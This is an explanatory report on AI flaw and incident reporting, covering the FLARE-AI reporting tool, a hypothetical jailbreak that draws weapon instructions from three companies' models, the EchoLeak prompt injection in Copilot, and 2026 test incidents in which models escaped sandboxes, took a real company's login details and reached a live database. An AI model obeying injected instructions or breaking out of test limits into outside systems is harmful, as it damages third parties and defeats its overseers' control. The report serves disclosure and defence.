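Critics of mandatory reporting argue that companies will report everything to protect themselves, and that their lawyers will remove anything useful. The first claim follows from the relative costs. If a report costs €5,000 to prepare and the fine for a missing one is €1 million, a company saves money on average by filing whenever the chance of a fine is above 0.5%. It would therefore report many events that it is almost sure don't qualify.

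There is some evidence for this from data protection. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, the UK's regulator said that its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week and that roughly a third concerned breaches below the reporting threshold. Those calls wasted a lot of effort, but the other two thirds or so were worth making.

An authority that receives too many reports can still miss the important ones. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a year, 50 of them important, and one person needs a working day to read each. It would need about five people to keep up. With two, it would soon have a backlog like NIST's and would often miss a seven-day limit for taking action. Short first reports and the code's rule on combining similar incidents reduce this problem. Authorities could also read reports of deaths first.

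SB 53's reporting threshold is so high that neither the hospital's mistake nor the Medicare intrusion would clearly qualify, so California is more likely to receive too few reports than too many. The state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027.

Defensive writing is harder to prevent. The Commission states that a report under Article 55 isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, so companies may still fear lawsuits. A cautious company could write only that the cause is "under investigation". The code makes that harder to keep up by requiring updates every four weeks and a root cause analysis in the final report.

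Authorities can also check what a company tells them. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the Omnibus lets the Office inspect a company's offices, fine it for misleading answers to a request, and order it to keep its data. If the Office compared even a small random sample of reports with the underlying logs, companies would have a reason to describe incidents accurately.

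## Sending one report to many recipients

Manufacturers can use the EU's single reporting platform, but a researcher who finds the same flaw in several companies' AI models usually has to fill in a separate form for each company. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that informing a dozen organisations this way could take a day or more.

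FLARE-AI is an open-source website that produces one report for many recipients. A little earlier, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed standard flaw reports, protections for researchers and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports on to everyone affected.

### Twelve existing systems

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems from AI developers, security coordinators and AI failure databases.

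| Feature | Systems out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Reporters can stay anonymous | 3 |
| The operator has a process for sharing reports with other organisations | 8 |
| There is a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Reporters get guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |

The eight systems with a sharing process include Anthropic's, Google's, and one of OpenAI's two forms. But a company with such a process might still not warn its competitors.

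OpenAI's security form is the shortest, with 7 fields. Longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE ATLAS has 53 fields covering 19 kinds, while the OECD's proposed framework covers 21 kinds with 29 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google have a field for whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Recipients called this information critical for deciding how quickly to act.

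### Short forms and detailed reports

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. People who receive reports wanted enough detail to judge and reproduce a flaw without having to contact the reporter. Developers asked for the reporter's country, because some of their legal obligations depend on it. Academic researchers pointed out that outsiders often can't know certain details, such as whether training data caused the problem.

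Suppose a form with six required fields gets 100 reports and engineers can reproduce 40 of them, while a form with 30 required fields gets 30 reports and they can reproduce 27. The short form leads to 13 more confirmed flaws, but engineers also spend time on 60 reports they can't confirm, instead of three. A company with few engineers might reasonably prefer the long form.

The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and the groups consulted didn't include ordinary users, although the form is also meant for them. Someone who has never reported a bug may find even the short version difficult.

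### How FLARE-AI works

A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question blocks the submission, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The site then directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.
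2. The other two answers determine the type of report, as the table below shows.
3. The site displays only the fields that fit the case. For example, questions about an attacker appear only if misuse is plausible. Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. A full report can have up to 30 fields, but contact details are optional.
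4. The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read.
5. The reporter downloads the file and can stop there. Otherwise, the site suggests developers, coordinators and databases, and the reporter chooses which of them should receive it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No misuse expected |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
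| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The file is in JSON-LD. JSON is a common text format that gives each piece of information a label, such as "version" or "severity". JSON-LD adds links to published definitions of those labels, so programs at different organisations can interpret them the same way. FLARE-AI takes general labels such as "author" from Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary, and defines its own labels for AI. It can also convert a report to the formats that CERT/CC and AVID use.

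A common format doesn't ensure that people make the same judgements. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, a researcher extracts confidential parts of a company's model. The researcher answers "yes" to the question about harm, although the discovery came from testing. Another researcher could reasonably answer "no", which would make the same finding a vulnerability instead of a security incident.

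### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose companies A, B and C trained their models separately, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets models from all three to give instructions for making a weapon. The report's main fields might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm so far | No |
| Usable with bad intent | Yes, so this is a vulnerability report |
| Child sexual abuse material | No |
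| Systems | A's model, version 4, on its website; B's model, version 2.1, through its programming interface; C's model, version unknown, in a phone app |
| Description | The same prompt gets weapon instructions from all three models |
| Steps to reproduce | The full prompt |
| Test results | A: 18 of 20 attempts; B: 9 of 20; C: 2 of 20 |
| Severity | Low for the individual user, high for society |
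| Session identifiers | One for each company, so that it can find the conversation in its logs |
| Public disclosure | None so far; planned in 90 days |

The form has separate severity ratings for individuals and society because a flaw may do little harm in one person's conversation but serious harm if it is widely used. The researcher should send the prompt only to recipients that need it.

| Destination | What it should receive | What it can do |
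|---|---|---|
| Companies A, B and C | The full report | Reproduce the jailbreak and strengthen their safeguards |
| CERT/CC | The full report | Look for other affected products and coordinate the companies' responses |
| AVID | A description without the prompt | Publish an entry |
| AIID | Nothing yet | Open a record if the jailbreak leads to harm |

Filing one report through FLARE-AI does save effort. In the survey, the security forms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC had at least 30 required fields in total, while FLARE-AI had six. But those six don't include the steps to reproduce a flaw, so a useful report of this jailbreak would take more work than filling in the required fields.

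Companies also don't accept every report they receive. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. If CERT/CC had also received the report, it could at least have asked the company what happened to it, though it would still have had to decide whether the jailbreak counted as a vulnerability.

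### Who has agreed to receive reports

Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with CERT/CC, MITRE, AIID, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They say that several of these organisations have committed to connect to it, which doesn't mean that all eight accept reports. At the launch on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described the site as a demo that delivered reports to "a few organizations", which they didn't name.

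CERT/CC is the best-documented recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating vulnerability reports. CERT/CC experts review a report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers.

Companies and the reporter can discuss a case in one shared space on VINCE, so CERT/CC doesn't have to relay every message. CERT/CC warns that a company without a VINCE account can't see the reports there, and a reporter without one gets no updates. Someone who reports a flaw anonymously through FLARE-AI may therefore never learn whether anyone fixed it.

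Connections like this one also need maintenance. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to require all reports meant for it to go through a newer platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. CERT/CC might still act on a report sent only to the older VINCE after that date, but the reporter couldn't expect CISA to. FLARE-AI's developers would therefore need a second connection, to VINCE-NT.

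There seem to be no published figures on how many reports FLARE-AI has delivered. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and dependent on AI companies' willingness to engage. Longpre and colleagues fixed problems such as confusing terms after security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. They didn't measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they leave its effects on reporting, triage and coordination to future research.

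A test of FLARE-AI could give some researchers access to it and have others use the existing forms. The test should count confirmed flaws and measure how long each affected company takes to fix them. Counting submissions alone would make FLARE-AI look successful even if most of the extra reports were useless.

### Finding the cause

A company may be able to block a jailbreak once it has the prompt, but it is harder to explain why an AI agent took a harmful series of actions. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into the system's design and training, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how it handled the task, such as overlooking an instruction. The table summarises what investigators would need to distinguish between these causes.

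| Information | What the report should include | What companies should keep for investigators | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Extracts from the logs, without private data | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning text, with times | The developer and the business that deployed the agent |
| System | Exact version, settings and links to public documentation | Training details, a record of changes and a way to rerun the same version | Mainly the developer |
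| Tools | Each tool's name, version and powers | What the agent did with it, any errors, and its state before and after | The developer or deployer; users may know which permissions they gave |

Public accounts of a flaw can leave out why the system failed. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a malicious email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the email's instructions as malicious or recognised them and obeyed anyway. The model's reasoning text might help explain this, although such text doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

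FLARE-AI's optional session identifier partly solves this problem by letting a reporter point the company to logs that the reporter can't see. But the logs must still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. A user who reported a failure after three months might therefore be too late. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. This would help investigators but leave more private data for someone to steal.

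### The 2026 evaluation incidents

In 2026, models from several developers entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Some of these cases involved the same testing company, Irregular, which makes them good examples for judging what earlier sharing could achieve.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place |
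| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 6 August | The OECD's monitor has a record of a case at Meta |
| September | Google discloses a case that also involved Irregular |

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during tests with Irregular because of a misconfiguration. In one test, the name Irregular invented for a target company also happened to match a real website's address. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes Irregular as saying it provided internet access "unintentionally".

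The attack on Hugging Face had a different cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, whereas Anthropic's models didn't need one. OpenAI's case with Irregular therefore seems separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google's later case probably had the same cause as Meta's, but the fact that both companies used the same testing company doesn't prove it.

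OpenAI's public disclosure in July led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in, and four of the six affected the same organisation (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published its findings nine days after the disclosure. This is the best evidence in these cases that sharing works, because Anthropic had missed the failures for months.

A reporting system would probably have made little difference before July, because Anthropic and two of the three organisations whose systems its models entered hadn't noticed the incidents. Anthropic had also told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so nobody had an obvious reason to look for real victims.

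If Anthropic had discovered the April incident at once and told Irregular, Irregular could have cut off internet access for all its customers' tests. That would have prevented every later incident with the same cause. How many there were depends on when each developer ran its tests, which the order of the disclosures doesn't show.

By 7 August, Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tested, according to a Semafor source familiar with the matter. Sharing Google's case sooner therefore probably wouldn't have prevented further break-ins through the same opening. But it could have helped the affected organisation check its systems, unless Google had already warned it privately.

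FLARE-AI would have been only partly suited to this problem because it suggests recipients mainly based on the AI system named in the report. A report about Claude would go to Anthropic, coordinators and databases, but not automatically to Irregular, its other customers or the organisation that Claude had entered. Longpre and colleagues want to extend the system to flaws that spread through suppliers, but their examples are shared training data and software connections rather than companies that test AI systems.

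A more direct approach would have been a contract clause requiring Irregular to tell all its customers within a day of learning that a model had reached the internet. Irregular knows who its customers are, so it wouldn't need a public form to find them. A wider report would still help developers that use other testing companies and may have made the same mistake.

Connecting such cases afterwards is harder. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) attributes the breach to a "misconfigured AI model", although the error was in the test environment, and it doesn't mention Irregular. Someone relying on that summary could easily miss the connection to Anthropic's incidents.

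No single organisation had all the information needed for a full explanation. Anthropic had the prompts and its models' activity, Irregular had the network settings, and the outside organisations had their own server records. Irregular said publicly that there was no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached. A professor told The Record that this statement could mislead readers, because the customers were the AI developers, not the organisations whose systems their models had entered. One of Anthropic's models had taken login details from a real company and reached a live database.

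### Leaks and unwanted reports

A report of an unrepaired flaw is more likely to leak when more organisations receive it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the report before the flaw is fixed, the risk of a leak is about 3% with three recipients and about 11% with twelve (1 − 0.99¹²).

FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally and by giving incident databases only information that is safe to publish. But Longpre and colleagues also describe features that let recipients search for reports, follow their status and export them in bulk. These features seem to require someone to store the reports, so the developers should explain who would store them and for how long. Either way, each recipient has its own copy, which is a good reason to send the jailbreak prompt only to the three companies and CERT/CC.

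Making it easy to send a report to many recipients also makes it easier to waste their time. Suppose someone uses AI to write 1,000 worthless reports and sends each to twelve recipients. If every recipient spends ten minutes on each report, they lose 2,000 hours in total. If one coordinator screens out the reports first, also spending ten minutes on each, the loss is about 167 hours. Security researchers suggested that FLARE-AI detect reports with similar meanings, since people could submit many slightly different versions of the same prompt.

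Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would verify submitters' identities before accepting their reports. This would discourage spam, but it would also exclude people who need to remain anonymous, such as employees afraid of losing their jobs. It would be fairer to accept anonymous reports but pass them on only after someone had reproduced the flaw. That would delay some urgent warnings, so a coordinator should be able to make exceptions.

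### Legal risk and rival companies

Testing a model for harmful answers can break its developer's terms of use. Piao and colleagues explain that disclosure programmes can offer researchers some protection from legal action, known as *safe harbour*. If a company excludes jailbreaks from its programme, it may be unclear whether that protection applies.

A researcher who has signed the agreement for one company's reward programme might break it by reporting a jailbreak to other companies as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's rules for one such programme, which forbid participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks outside it without consent. OpenAI's programme also requires confidentiality.

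FLARE-AI can't change those contracts, but its wording avoids some legal risk. The developers renamed a field from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the old name could sound like an admission by the reporter. Real protection has to come from companies or legislators. Anthropic, for example, has a programme for cyber-related jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 that doesn't require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement and lets them report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The programme pays no rewards and covers only that kind of jailbreak.

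Companies may also be unwilling to share. A company that warns its competitors helps them improve their products and reveals a weakness in its own. It may also avoid acknowledging a report for fear of lawsuits. FLARE-AI avoids part of this problem by letting the researcher report to every company directly. It can't make a company explain how it fixed the flaw, which may be the most useful information for the others.

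The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, arranged an agreement to share such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much members use the agreement. Even a yearly count of the flaws shared and repaired would help outsiders judge whether it works, without revealing how to exploit them.
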